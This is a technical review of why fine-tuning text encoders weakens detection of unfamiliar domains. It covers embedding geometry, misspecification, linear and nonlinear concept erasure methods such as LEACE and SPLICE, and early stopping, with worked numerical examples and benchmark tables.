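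The newsgroup test was unusually hard. In the usual alphabetical numbering, baseball and hockey are next to each other, as are cars and motorcycles, so splitting the groups into odd and even separates similar topics. Jelenić and colleagues also removed headers, signatures and quoted passages, which can reveal a group without mentioning its subject. The experiment used only one dataset pair for each kind of shift, so it can't establish whether BLOOD would keep its lead on domains whose texts are no longer than the training texts.

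## Why does training on labels hide text from unfamiliar domains?

Researchers have offered three compatible explanations for why fine-tuning makes it harder to detect far-domain text, meaning text whose source or style differs strongly from the training data. Fine-tuning may weaken general features such as length and word order. It also splits the training texts into class clusters, and far-domain text can fall among those clusters. More basically, a classifier can assign labels correctly without using the features that mark novelty. The evidence partly supports each explanation but does not show how much each factor contributes.

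### Does the encoder lose general features?

Chen and colleagues looked for such a loss with probes, simple classifiers that predict one property of a text from its embedding. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the film-review sentences in SST2 and probed it at several points during training. They trained each probe on 100,000 examples. One predicted sentence length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, as in "the film was good very". Neither property indicates whether a review is favourable.

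As fine-tuning went on, the classifier became better at judging reviews, but both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for detecting IMDB's full-length reviews fell. Chen and colleagues report similar trends on their other background-shift data.

Length is a plausible cause, because it nearly separates these two collections. If the embedding records length less clearly, distances between embeddings may separate them less well. Word order is a less plausible cause, since both collections contain ordinary English. The drop in the word-order probe's accuracy is more likely a sign that fine-tuning weakens many general features at once.

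The correlation does not establish that losing these features caused the decline. Fine-tuning changes the whole encoder, so anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with detection. The length probe also used single sentences, so it did not directly test whether the embeddings still distinguish a 19-token text from a 230-token one. Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by restoring some of the lost detection with training methods meant to preserve pre-trained features. But those methods preserve much more than length and word order, so the result does not show which features matter.

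A probe and a distance also measure different things. The Mahalanobis distance divides by variance, so it doesn't change if fine-tuning shrinks one direction equally for every text. If headlines have a variance of 1 on the style axis and a tweet lies 4 from their mean, the axis adds 4²/1 = 16 to the tweet's score. If the axis shrinks tenfold, the tweet lies 0.4 from the mean and the variance is 0.01, so the axis still adds 0.4²/0.01 = 16. The score falls only if something else hides the difference, such as unrelated differences between headlines. If these add a variance of 0.09 in the shrunken direction, the total variance is 0.10 and the axis adds only 0.4²/0.10 = 1.6.

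The nearest-neighbour score has no such correction, so shrinking the style axis is enough to weaken it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, both scores worsened by about the same amount, which suggests that differences in style became harder to distinguish from other variation as well as smaller.

Information about novelty can also survive training in a form that distance-based detectors don't pick up. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20 Newsgroups without the group on Mac hardware, then tried to detect posts from that group. Detectors given only familiar posts had AUROCs between 51% and 60%, while a linear classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and novel posts reached 88%. The classifier's inputs were 77 numbers describing how the embedding responds when parts of the network are switched off. One of the detectors given only familiar posts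 used the same numbers.

This was a new topic rather than a new domain, so it doesn't show what happened to IMDB reviews, but it does show that poor detection doesn't prove the information is missing. A direct test would train a classifier at each stage of fine-tuning to separate SST2 from IMDB. If the classifier remained accurate while the distance failed to separate them, the information would still be there. Chen and colleagues did not report such a test.

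### How fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings

Uppaal and colleagues measured the arrangement of the embeddings in three ways. If μ_c is the centre of class c and ∠ is the angle between two vectors, then

dispersion = average of ∠(μᵢ, μⱼ) over all pairs of different classes

compactness = average of ∠(z, μ_y) over the ID texts, where y is the text's own class

separability = average over OOD texts of min_c ∠(z, μ_c) − average over ID texts of min_c ∠(z, μ_c)

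The paper defines these measures with cosines but reports them in degrees. High dispersion means the classes are far apart, and a low compactness figure means the texts within each class are close together. Separability is how much farther novel texts lie from their nearest class centre, on average, than familiar texts do. If sports headlines lie 45 degrees away on average and ordinary headlines 10 degrees away, separability is 35 degrees.

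The table compares the pre-trained encoder with the same encoder after a single pass through the training data with cross-entropy.

| Training data | Dispersion, before → after | Compactness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.5° → 91.0° | 4.3° → 19.6° |
| IMDB | 0.6° → 87.0° | 6.1° → 21.8° |
| HuffPost | 3.1° → 88.7° | 9.2° → 33.9° |

Before fine-tuning, a typical newsgroup post was nearly three times as far from the centre of its own class as the class centres were from one another, so the 20 groups formed a single cluster. After one pass of fine-tuning, the centres were almost at right angles, and a typical post was only about a fifth as far from its own centre as the centres were from one another. Twenty equally separated directions can be at most 93 degrees apart, so there was little room to separate the classes further.

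The nearest-neighbour score gives independent evidence of this split. Uppaal and colleagues varied k, the rank of the neighbour whose distance sets the score, with 20 Newsgroups as the training data. The fine-tuned detector worked well until k reached roughly the size of a class, between 400 and 600 posts. Beyond that, even a familiar post's k-th neighbour is in a different class, so the distance between them looks more like that of a novel text. The pre-trained detector had no such limit, as expected if it places all the training posts in a single cluster.

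The split makes a held-out class easier to detect because it opens gaps where a text that fits no known class can fall. On HuffPost, separability rose from 0.1 degrees before fine-tuning to about 12 degrees after one pass.

Before fine-tuning, far-domain text is easy to detect because it lies outside the single cluster of familiar text. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned encoder maps such text imperfectly towards the known classes it most resembles, so it ends up between them. The familiar region is now spread over many directions, and text from elsewhere can fall near part of it.

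But this puts both kinds of novel text in the gaps between classes, so it can't by itself explain why one becomes easier to detect and the other harder. Part of the reason is that the pre-trained detector already caught all the RTE inference pairs, so it could only get worse on them, but it had plenty of room to improve on new HuffPost classes. After fine-tuning, the RTE pairs were still easier to detect than the new HuffPost classes.

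A text from a distant domain may be embedded close to the training texts if it shares their labels. Fine-tuning on IMDB trains the encoder to group favourable reviews together. A short sentence that praises a film contains the same cues, so a successful encoder should place it with them. A classifier that generalises better to a new source may therefore make that source harder to detect as new from its embeddings.

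### Do the measurements track detection?

If geometry explains detection, separability should fall when detection gets worse. We can check this against the figures that Uppaal and colleagues recorded after each pass. The FPR95 in the table is for the Mahalanobis distance.

| Training data → novel data | Loss | Passes | Compactness | Separability | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost → new classes | Cross-entropy | 1 | 38.3° | 13.3° | 62.6% |
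| HuffPost → new classes | Cross-entropy | 10 | 23.6° | 22.2° | 47.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | Cross-entropy | 1 | 24.3° | 26.6° | 22.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | Cross-entropy | 10 | 14.3° | 29.7° | 28.5% |
| IMDB → SST2 | Cross-entropy | 1 | 21.8° | 8.4° | 25.4% |
| IMDB → SST2 | Cross-entropy | 10 | 14.3° | 15.8° | 61.8% |
| IMDB → SST2 | Supervised contrastive | 1 | 19.2° | 11.3° | 38.1% |
| IMDB → SST2 | Supervised contrastive | 10 | 4.2° | 8.3° | 80.0% |

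(These are mostly single runs, and some one-pass figures differ slightly from those in the paper's summary tables.)

Average separability is a poor guide to detection. Training with cross-entropy raised separability in all three tests but improved detection only for the new HuffPost classes. On IMDB and SST2, separability nearly doubled, but the share of missed sentences more than doubled.

Adding compactness to separability gives a rough estimate of how far the novel texts lie from their nearest class centre. With cross-entropy, the SST2 sentences were about 30 degrees away after both one training pass and ten. The rise in separability came almost entirely from the IMDB reviews, which moved closer to their own centres. This shift should have made the SST2 sentences easier to detect.

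An average can stay the same while the spread changes. Suppose the threshold is 25 degrees and four film sentences each lie 30 degrees from the nearest centre, so the detector flags all four. If two move to 10 degrees and two to 50, the average is still 30, but the detector now flags only two. Alternatively, a minority of familiar reviews with mixed opinions may have moved into the gap between the classes. The detector must accept 95% of familiar reviews, so a few distant ones can force a looser threshold. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

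The mismatch affects more than the Mahalanobis distance. The FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score, which depends only on angles, also rose, from 43.2% to 74.1%.

The collapse is clearer with the supervised contrastive loss. By the same estimate, the unfamiliar SST2 sentences moved from about 30 degrees to about 12 degrees from the nearest class centre, while the two centres moved to 168 degrees apart, close to the maximum of 180. Training pulled the familiar reviews into two tight groups and moved the unfamiliar sentences most of the way with them. This is the strongest evidence for the geometric explanation, although it comes from one pair of datasets.

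### Does a classifier learn the right thing?

The third explanation concerns the training objective. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes the problem as misspecification, meaning that a method measures something other than what its user wants to know. The user wants to know whether a text comes from a different distribution, but a distance-based detector measures whether the text's features are far from those of the training data. The detector is therefore wrong whenever a novel text produces familiar features or a familiar text produces unusual ones.

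The researchers identify two ways in which distances fail:

- The features may be indistinguishable. A classifier can separate its known classes without learning what sets a new class apart.
- The useful features may be present but outweighed by irrelevant ones. Which features are useful depends on the novel data, and the engineer doesn't have those data when choosing a distance.

An image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks illustrates the first failure. It reached 95% accuracy on those classes, but when it was given dogs, the Mahalanobis distance distinguished them from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of cats, since the task had not required the network to learn how the two differ.

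To measure both failures in larger models, they took four classifiers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet and built an "oracle" for each set of novel images. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and novel images, though a real detector would not have the novel images for training. The researchers treat any error the oracle still makes as irreducible. They also chose the 32 to 256 directions that worked best for each set of novel images, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. This raised the average AUROC by more than 10 points. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer could not reuse the same directions for every set.

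The oracle's error is a useful reference point, but "irreducible" is too strong a word for it, because other methods could do better with the same features. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it draws a single flat boundary and cannot separate novel items at −3 and +3 from familiar items around 0, whereas a Mahalanobis distance can.

The evidence from text is thinner. The researchers tested BART, a language model fine-tuned on the inference collection MNLI, where it was 96.3% accurate. They used scores based on the classifier's outputs instead of distances. At the usual threshold, at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, an inference collection built from image captions, passed as familiar. So did 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which is built from questions about Wikipedia articles. (The paper's main text gives a figure above 92% for QNLI, which conflicts with its table.) SNLI uses the same three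 labels as MNLI, so the SNLI result shows insensitivity to a change of source but doesn't show that the model would miss a new class.

Replacing the measured covariance with progressively simpler versions improved detection on ImageNet features, even though the simpler versions described the familiar images less well. In earlier work on text intents, Podolskiy and colleagues found the opposite, with distances that used the covariance performing far better than Euclidean distance. Advice about distances may therefore not transfer from images to text.

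The text case also differs because RoBERTa is pre-trained. It starts with features learned from a large body of text, whereas the small image network in the dog experiment learned all its features from three classes. The misspecification argument explains why training on labels need not preserve RoBERTa's features, but not why it should destroy them. The supervised contrastive loss is a more direct reason, because it penalises any difference between texts with the same label, including differences of style.

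Larger models and broader pre-training reduce the problem for images but don't remove it. Even the largest vision model in the study, which was pre-trained on images from across the internet, had an oracle error of more than 5% on the hardest novel images. Models did much better when their pre-training data included images from the same source as the novel ones.

Balachandran treats the argument as complementary and does not dispute it. Across 19 test settings, classifiers with labelled novel examples reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched them. This fits the claim that useful features are often present but hard to identify in advance.

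The same work also shows that some apparent detection failures are errors in the test. In a document-classification test, one detector had an AUROC of 32.6% because the supposedly novel class, office memos, was in the training data, and the detector correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. This doesn't weaken the argument about classes that really are new.

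### New classes can disappear in the same way

The misspecification argument also suggests that fine-tuning can make new topics harder to detect, although it usually makes them easier. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to separate requests for repeat prescriptions from requests for appointments. The classifier can do this using only words about medicines and dates. A patient then writes, "My lips swelled up after this morning's tablets." This message belongs to a new class, reports of bad reactions, but it is about medicine, so the classifier may treat it as a prescription request.

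The message stands out because it reports a problem, while every training message asks for something. Suppose one axis represents subject, with prescriptions at +2, appointments at −2 and a variance of 0.25 within each class. A second axis represents whether a message is a request or a report, and training messages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on it. The new message is at (2, 4), so its class-conditional distance is 0²/0.25 + 4²/1 = 16, and the detector flags it.

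The subject axis alone is enough to predict the two labels. If fine-tuning removes the second axis, the message's distance falls to 0 and the detector treats it as a typical prescription request. A complaint about parking, at 0 on the subject axis, still scores 2²/0.25 = 16. Average detection across both kinds of novel message could therefore improve with fine-tuning even though the detector misses the dangerous kind.

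Under Arora and colleagues' definition, the difference between a request and a report is a background feature rather than a semantic one, because it does not vary with this classifier's known labels. Yet that difference defines the new class in this example. An engineer therefore can't tell from the known labels alone which features are safe to discard.

### Does the margin loss preserve domain information?

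The margin loss reduced the damage to background-shift detection, mostly on the two film-review tests. Chen and colleagues did not probe encoders trained with it, so any explanation of how it works is conjecture.

The simplest possibility is that the margin loss preserves more information about length or source. It stops pushing classes apart once they are separated by the margin, so it might disturb general features less than the supervised contrastive loss does. But a smaller disturbance would not explain why, after training on SST2, the margin loss also missed far fewer IMDB reviews than cross-entropy alone, which has no contrastive term.

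Domain information in the lengths of the embeddings is unlikely to be the main reason for the margin loss's advantage over the supervised contrastive loss, which ignores length. The cosine version of the margin loss, which also ignores length, kept most of the advantage. The standard margin loss also pulls the lengths of same-class embeddings together, while the supervised contrastive loss leaves them free to vary.

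The margin loss might instead help by making the classes more compact, without preserving more domain information. Suppose the training texts have a variance of 1 on the style axis and a far-domain text lies at 4, so its score is 4²/1 = 16. If training cuts the variance to 0.04 and moves the far-domain text to 2, its score rises to 2²/0.04 = 100, even though the difference in style has halved. But if the text moves to 0.2, its score falls to 1. Compact classes help only if the unfamiliar texts don't contract along with them, and the SST2 sentences did contract under the supervised contrastive loss.

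The margin loss helped in only one direction on the toxicity data, which is evidence against a general claim that it preserves information. Two tests would help show whether it preserves information or only gives more weight to the differences that remain: probing margin-trained encoders for text length and source, and measuring how much the representations of familiar and unfamiliar texts each contract.

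## Can domain and style be removed from the embeddings?

Linear erasure can remove the average difference between text sources if examples labelled by source are available. In tests on clustering and search, this made distances between embeddings depend more on subject. A brief literature search found no study that applied erasure to a text novelty detector, so its effect there is uncertain. The mathematics suggests that erasure could stop a detector from flagging political tweets but would do much less to help it find sports headlines, which share a source with the training data.

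The methods need texts from at least two sources. If every text is a headline from one news site, the source label never changes, so no direction in the embedding can covary with it. The publisher would have to add texts from another source, such as tweets, and label each text by its source.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), removes one direction at a time when there are two sources:

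1. Train a linear classifier to predict the source from the embedding. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove the component along w from every embedding: x′ = x − w(wᵀx)/(wᵀw).
3. Train a new classifier on the results, and repeat until it can no longer beat guessing.

Removing one classifier direction is often not enough. Suppose the average tweet lies 2 units from the average headline on the style axis and 1 unit on the topic axis, and that texts within each source have a variance of 4 in style and 1 in topic. For Gaussian groups, the best linear classifier divides the difference on each axis by the variance on that axis, so its weight vector w is proportional to (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1). Removing that direction still leaves 60% of the distance between the two averages, which a new classifier can use. A second pass would remove the rest, but it would also leave no information in the embedding,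 which has only two dimensions.

Later methods tried to remove less. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) set up a game in which one side chooses a small set of directions to remove and the other trains a linear classifier to recover the attribute. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed removing the direction between the two group means. In experiments on gender in word embeddings, this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, though INLP did better on one test of bias. The projection also changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, which would help a detector that uses the nearest-neighbour score.

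### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict the source better than a constant guess if, and only if, every source has the same mean embedding. Linear erasure therefore requires removing only the differences between the means, which span one direction for two sources and at most k − 1 directions for k sources.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), finds the smallest change that makes the means equal:

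1. Label each text with its source, for example z = 0 for a headline and z = 1 for a tweet.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance S of all the embeddings, and a vector v containing the covariance of each embedding number with z. For two sources, v points from the average headline towards the average tweet.
3. Whiten the embeddings by computing u = S^(−1/2)(x − μ). Every direction now has a variance of 1, and no two directions covary.
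4. Remove each text's component along the whitened source direction, S^(−1/2)v.
5. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

For two sources, these steps combine into a single formula:

r(x) = μ + [I − v vᵀS⁻¹ / (vᵀS⁻¹v)] (x − μ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The formula collapses the direction v for any S. The whitening determines where the texts' embeddings end up, and keeps the average distance they move as small as possible.

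Suppose S = I, so style and topic each have variance 1 and do not covary. If v is proportional to (1, 0), differences in style vanish and differences in topic stay the same. If tweets also tend to cover different topics, v might be proportional to (2, 1). A difference of 1 unit in topic then becomes (−0.4, 0.8), which keeps 80% of its squared length. A difference of 1 unit in style becomes (0.2, −0.4), which keeps 20%. Erasure therefore removes some of the topic and leaves some of the style.

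Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, which took 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE also left a linear classifier no better than chance at identifying gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% after retraining.

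### What erasure does to the novelty score

Whitening turns the Mahalanobis distance into an ordinary squared length, because (x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) = ‖u‖². Removing one component of u therefore lowers the score by exactly the square of that component. If d is a text's displacement from the mean and Σ is the covariance that the detector uses, then

MD_after = MD_before − (vᵀΣ⁻¹d)² / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The detector can use the mean and covariance of the headlines alone, even if the engineer fitted the eraser to headlines and tweets together. The formula still holds as long as the engineer recomputes the mean and covariance after erasure. The same formula applies to the distance to each class.

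The table uses the earlier example, which has a style axis and a topic axis, with the known classes at +2 and −2 on the topic axis. The eraser removes the style axis, so v is proportional to (1, 0).

| Text | Position (style, topic) | Class-agnostic, before → after | Class-conditional, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports headline | (0, 0) | 0 → 0 | 16 → 16 |
| Political tweet | (4, 2) | 16.94 → 0.94 | 16 → 0 |

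With the class-conditional distance, the detector now flags the sports headline and accepts the tweet, as the publisher wants. The relative Mahalanobis distance achieved the same result through a milder form of cancellation that leaves the embeddings unchanged.

However, erasure did not raise the sports headline's score. It can make such headlines easier to detect only by reducing the variation among familiar ones. In the example, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar headlines falls from about 6 to 3.8 because only one of the two axes remains. Removing one direction from a 768-number embedding would normally lower the threshold by a much smaller proportion. If the encoder places sports headlines among the political ones, as pre-trained encoders often do with unseen news classes, removing the difference between headlines and tweets will not separate sports from politics.

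Erasure could improve the nearest-neighbour score more if the training set mixes sources. A political tweet at (4, 2) and a political headline at (0, 2) are 4 units apart before erasure and 0 afterwards. Each text then has more close neighbours on its own topic, so a smaller distance is enough to mark a text as novel.

### Evidence from clustering and search

Fan and colleagues tested LEACE in *The Medium Is Not the Message* with ten embedding models, all designed to place texts with similar meanings close together. The clustering tests used newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and presidential executive orders, each labelled with one of 21 policy topics. They erased information about the source from the embeddings, sorted the texts into 21 clusters, and measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster.

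The table averages the purity of the ten models.

| Sources | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | 32.0% | 47.0% |
| Orders and newspapers | 33.6% | 41.7% |
| Bills and orders | 39.0% | 45.7% |
| All three | 27.6% | 41.0% |

Purity rose by 0.1 to 19.2 percentage points across all models and combinations of sources. Even after erasure, more than half the texts were in clusters where a different topic was the most common, so the source was only one of several obstacles to grouping by topic.

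The search tests used pairs of documents about the same event or court case. In some pairs, the two documents were in different languages, such as German and Italian summaries of a Swiss court decision. In others, they came from different publishers, such as summaries of a US Supreme Court case from Wikipedia and the legal database LexisNexis. Recall@1 is the share of documents whose counterpart was the closest text in the pool.

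| Documents | Model | Recall@1 before | Recall@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss rulings, German and Italian | E5-large (multilingual) | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| Swiss rulings, German and Italian | Nomic-v2 | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| Swiss rulings, German and Italian | MiniLM | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | E5-large (multilingual) | 20.9% | 38.1% |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | GIST-large | 30.5% | 41.4% |

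The difference between E5-large and MiniLM shows that erasure can expose meaning the embeddings already share across languages but can't create it. E5-large apparently represented the meaning of German and Italian texts similarly but placed the two languages in separate regions, so removing the offset between them brought the pairs together. MiniLM's embeddings had little shared meaning across the two languages.

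The gains also depended on how strongly the source affected the embeddings. Across the paired datasets, Recall@1 rose more where a single direction accounted for a larger share of the total variance (correlation 0.79). In the German and French court summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly.

To look for side effects, Fan and colleagues tested two erasers, one fitted to bills and newspapers and the other to legal summaries, on unrelated benchmarks with two models. On eight legal and news retrieval tasks, scored from 0 to 1, no result fell by more than 0.009. Scores on eight sentence similarity tests did not fall.

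These results make it plausible that erasure would bring a political tweet closer to political headlines, which is what the publisher needs. They don't show whether a new topic would stay far enough from the known ones to be detected, because search only requires the right document to be closer than the others in the pool, while novelty detection depends on how far away the closest training text is.

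### When topic and source are correlated

An eraser can damage topic information if the sources cover topics in different proportions. Suppose half of the headlines and three quarters of the tweets are political, and the rest are about business. Political texts lie at +2 on the topic axis and business texts at −2, whatever their source. The average headline then lies at 0 on the topic axis, and the average tweet at 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. The two averages also lie 2 units apart in style, so the vector v is proportional to (2, 1).

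After LEACE, any two texts that differ only by a multiple of (2, 1) have the same embedding. The one remaining coordinate is proportional to topic minus half of style.

| Text | Position (style, topic) | Remaining coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Average political headline | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Average political tweet | (2, 2) | 1 |
| Average business headline | (0, −2) | −2 |
| Average business tweet | (2, −2) | −3 |
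| Sports headline | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Political tweet in a very unusual style | (4, 2) | 0 |

After erasure, headlines and tweets have the same overall mean of 0, as guaranteed. But political tweets still differ from political headlines, and business tweets still differ from business headlines. Worse, the sports headline and the unusual political tweet now occupy the same point, so no detector can accept one and flag the other. Their class-conditional distances both fall from 16 to 8.

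He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved a general version of this result for two classes and two sources. If class and source are associated, and the sources have equal mean embeddings both overall and within each class, then the two classes must also have equal means. They therefore proposed task-conditional LEACE, which removes only the differences between sources within each class. In the example, both differences are (2, 0), so the method would erase style and leave topic intact. Fitting it requires texts labelled with both class and source, but it can then transform new texts without labels.

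The experiments used images. In a collection of chest X-rays, 88% of the images that showed a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. After ordinary LEACE removed information about the tube, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Linear classifiers also lost diagnostic accuracy under ordinary LEACE. The task-conditional version recovered most of that accuracy, while information about the tube within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of its level under ordinary LEACE.

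A publisher with labelled tweets could get much the same benefit by choosing equal numbers of political and business tweets before fitting ordinary LEACE. In the example, the topic difference between the sources would then disappear, and v would be proportional to (2, 0).

Unlabelled tweets create a more serious problem for novelty detection. Suppose a third axis represents sport and has a variance of 1 among headlines. A quarter of the tweets are about sport and lie at 4 on this axis, so the average tweet differs from the average headline by 2 in style and 1 in sport. Erasing the direction between these averages lowers the score of a sports headline at 4 on the sport axis by a fifth, from 16 to 12.8. If tweets differed from headlines mainly because more of them were about sport, the eraser would remove most of the evidence of novelty. The engineer should therefore fit the eraser only to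 tweets about known topics.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, took another approach to correlated attributes. Their method, SPLICE, removes the source direction v but requires the covariance between the embeddings and the class labels to stay the same. If P is the matrix that transforms the embeddings and c is their covariance with the labels, the two conditions are

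Pv = 0 and Pc = c

One test compared two erasure methods, SPLICE and LEACE, by using them to remove language from embeddings of toxic and harmless comments in English, German and French. The stronger the association between language and toxicity in the training data, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE at recognising toxic comments in test data without that association.

SPLICE would not help every novelty detector. Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either method, because both methods collapse the same direction and an invertible linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. The Mahalanobis distance is also the same after either method if the engineer recomputes the mean and covariance, because an invertible linear map then leaves it unchanged.

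In the earlier example with S = I and v proportional to (2, 1), suppose the class labels covary only with topic. SPLICE then keeps 100% of the squared length of a topic difference and 25% for a style difference, while LEACE keeps 80% and 20%. The ratio is 4 to 1 in both cases, and the Mahalanobis distance depends only on such ratios. Choosing between SPLICE and LEACE could affect a nearest-neighbour score, which does not correct for covariance, but the experiments did not include one.

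### What linear erasure leaves behind

Equal means prevent a linear classifier from identifying the source, but the Mahalanobis distance is quadratic, so differences in variance still affect it. Suppose that after erasure, headlines and tweets both have a mean of 0 on some remaining axis, with a variance of 1 for headlines and 9 for tweets. A detector fitted to the headlines gives tweets an average squared distance of 9, compared with 1 for headlines. If this were the only axis and both groups were Gaussian, a threshold that accepted 95% of headlines would still reject about half of the tweets.

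The means may also differ slightly on new texts, because the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. According to He and colleagues, the squared difference that remains grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples, so ten times as many examples would reduce it to about a tenth. They also warn against the common check of training a source classifier on the erased embeddings and confirming that it performs at chance, because this result is automatic on the fitting data. A useful check would use new texts, test each class separately and include nonlinear classifiers.

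*What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) questions a related assumption, that the transformed dataset resembles one in which the embeddings and the attribute were independent from the start. When the eraser gives headlines and tweets the same sample mean, a headline above that mean on some axis must be balanced by other headlines that average slightly below the mean, while the tweets average exactly the mean. Each headline is therefore slightly further from the average of the other headlines than from the average tweet. The effect is small in a large sample, and an engineer can avoid it by fitting the eraser and the detector to different texts.

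Nonlinear methods try to remove more than the difference in means. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the attribute, then moves each embedding x to a point where the network should be undecided. If f(x) is the network's log-odds for the attribute and ∇f(x) is the direction in which they rise fastest, each step is

x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The process then repeats with a new network. Unlike INLP, the method doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, because the direction can differ from text to text.

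Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead introduce LEOPARD, which keeps a chosen number of dimensions in which the groups' whole distributions match as closely as possible. It works better on text when LEACE first removes the linear differences. They compared it with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, by erasing gender from embeddings of biographies and the difference between African-American and Standard American English from embeddings of tweets. They then measured how well nonlinear classifiers could recover the erased attribute, and how well a classifier could still predict profession from the biography embeddings and sentiment from the tweet embeddings.

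| Method | Gender recovered | Profession accuracy | Dialect recovered | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE | 55.9% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 70.2% |

Guessing would give 53.5% for gender and 50% for dialect, so all three methods removed most of the recoverable information. LEOPARD kept 150 dimensions for the biographies and 15 for the tweets. The dialect test is more relevant to novelty detection because dialect is a style of writing. Removing it with FaRM or KRaM lowered sentiment accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, whereas erasing gender lowered profession accuracy by at least 14.5 points.

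One likely reason is that the tweet data were balanced so that dialect and sentiment were not associated, while gender and profession are associated in the biographies. The encoder may also have contributed, since the tweet embeddings came from a model already fine-tuned to recognise sentiment.

Neither accuracy figure shows whether the embeddings still contain the information a detector needs to recognise a new class. LEOPARD removed about four fifths of the dimensions of the biography embeddings, and those dimensions could have distinguished a profession that was missing from the training labels. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data were generated.

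### Styles without labels

An eraser fitted to headlines and tweets removes only the difference between those two sources, so the detector will still flag forum posts if they differ from headlines in another direction. Fan and colleagues' benchmark results are consistent with this limit. Their erasers did not worsen detection on other datasets but barely improved it, even when an eraser fitted to legal summaries was applied to other legal texts. Adding more labelled sources would widen the coverage, but each one would require erasing another direction from the embeddings.

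Too many small sources can also be a problem for erasure. Fan and colleagues tried to erase the publisher from the embeddings of paired English news articles, but search did not improve. The articles came from dozens of publishers, many with only a handful of texts each. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar publishers into broader groups, such as local and national newspapers.

An engineer who has no source labels might remove the direction in which the embeddings vary most, assuming that it represents the source. When Fan and colleagues tested this on Supreme Court summaries, it helped some models and made others worse than no erasure. Unlike LEACE, it also sharply reduced performance on other retrieval tasks. Fan and colleagues also tried generating labels automatically, but this did not improve search or similarity comparisons.

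Nuisance-robust training changes the classifier instead of correcting its finished embeddings. Zhang and Ranganath (2023) used it to detect images from new classes that share a nuisance feature, such as the background, with the training images. Their method breaks the association between label and background during training, and encourages the network to learn features that don't depend on the background. They report that this improved detection. A sports headline in the site's usual style poses a similar problem, but we can't tell from image results how well the approach would work on text.

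### What a detector loses

A detector cannot use an erased direction to recognise an unfamiliar domain. In the first example, the political tweet's class-conditional distance fell from 16 to 0 because style was the only evidence that it was unusual. That result suits the publisher but not the hospital. Erasure can also make sources that the engineer never meant to accept look more familiar. If spam differs from ordinary messages in the same direction as tweets do, perhaps because both use slang and many links, an eraser fitted to tweets will have this effect on spam.

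How much erasure weakens the detection of unfamiliar domains depends on how much of the difference between domains lies in the erased directions. A pre-trained encoder may separate two domains in many ways, including differences in spread that linear erasure does not remove. Removing one direction might barely affect the detection of an unfamiliar domain, but it would also do little to make the detector ignore style. An engineer can measure the effect by comparing novelty scores before and after erasure, using texts from each source that were not used to fit the eraser.

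## Can one system detect both new topics and unfamiliar domains?

A system can better detect both new topics and unfamiliar domains if it keeps some of the pre-trained encoder's information alongside what fine-tuning adds, but no system described here detects both reliably. The remedies that need the least computation keep one encoder and either fine-tune it less or use more of its layers. Others run the pre-trained and fine-tuned encoders side by side, or train an encoder to detect changes of background.

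### Stopping early

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, which ends fine-tuning before detection of unfamiliar domains deteriorates too much. These are some of their results by training pass with cross-entropy.

| Training data → novel data | Passes | Accuracy on known classes | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → SST2 | 1 | 93.8% | 25.4% | 43.2% |
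| IMDB → SST2 | 10 | 93.9% | 61.8% | 74.1% |
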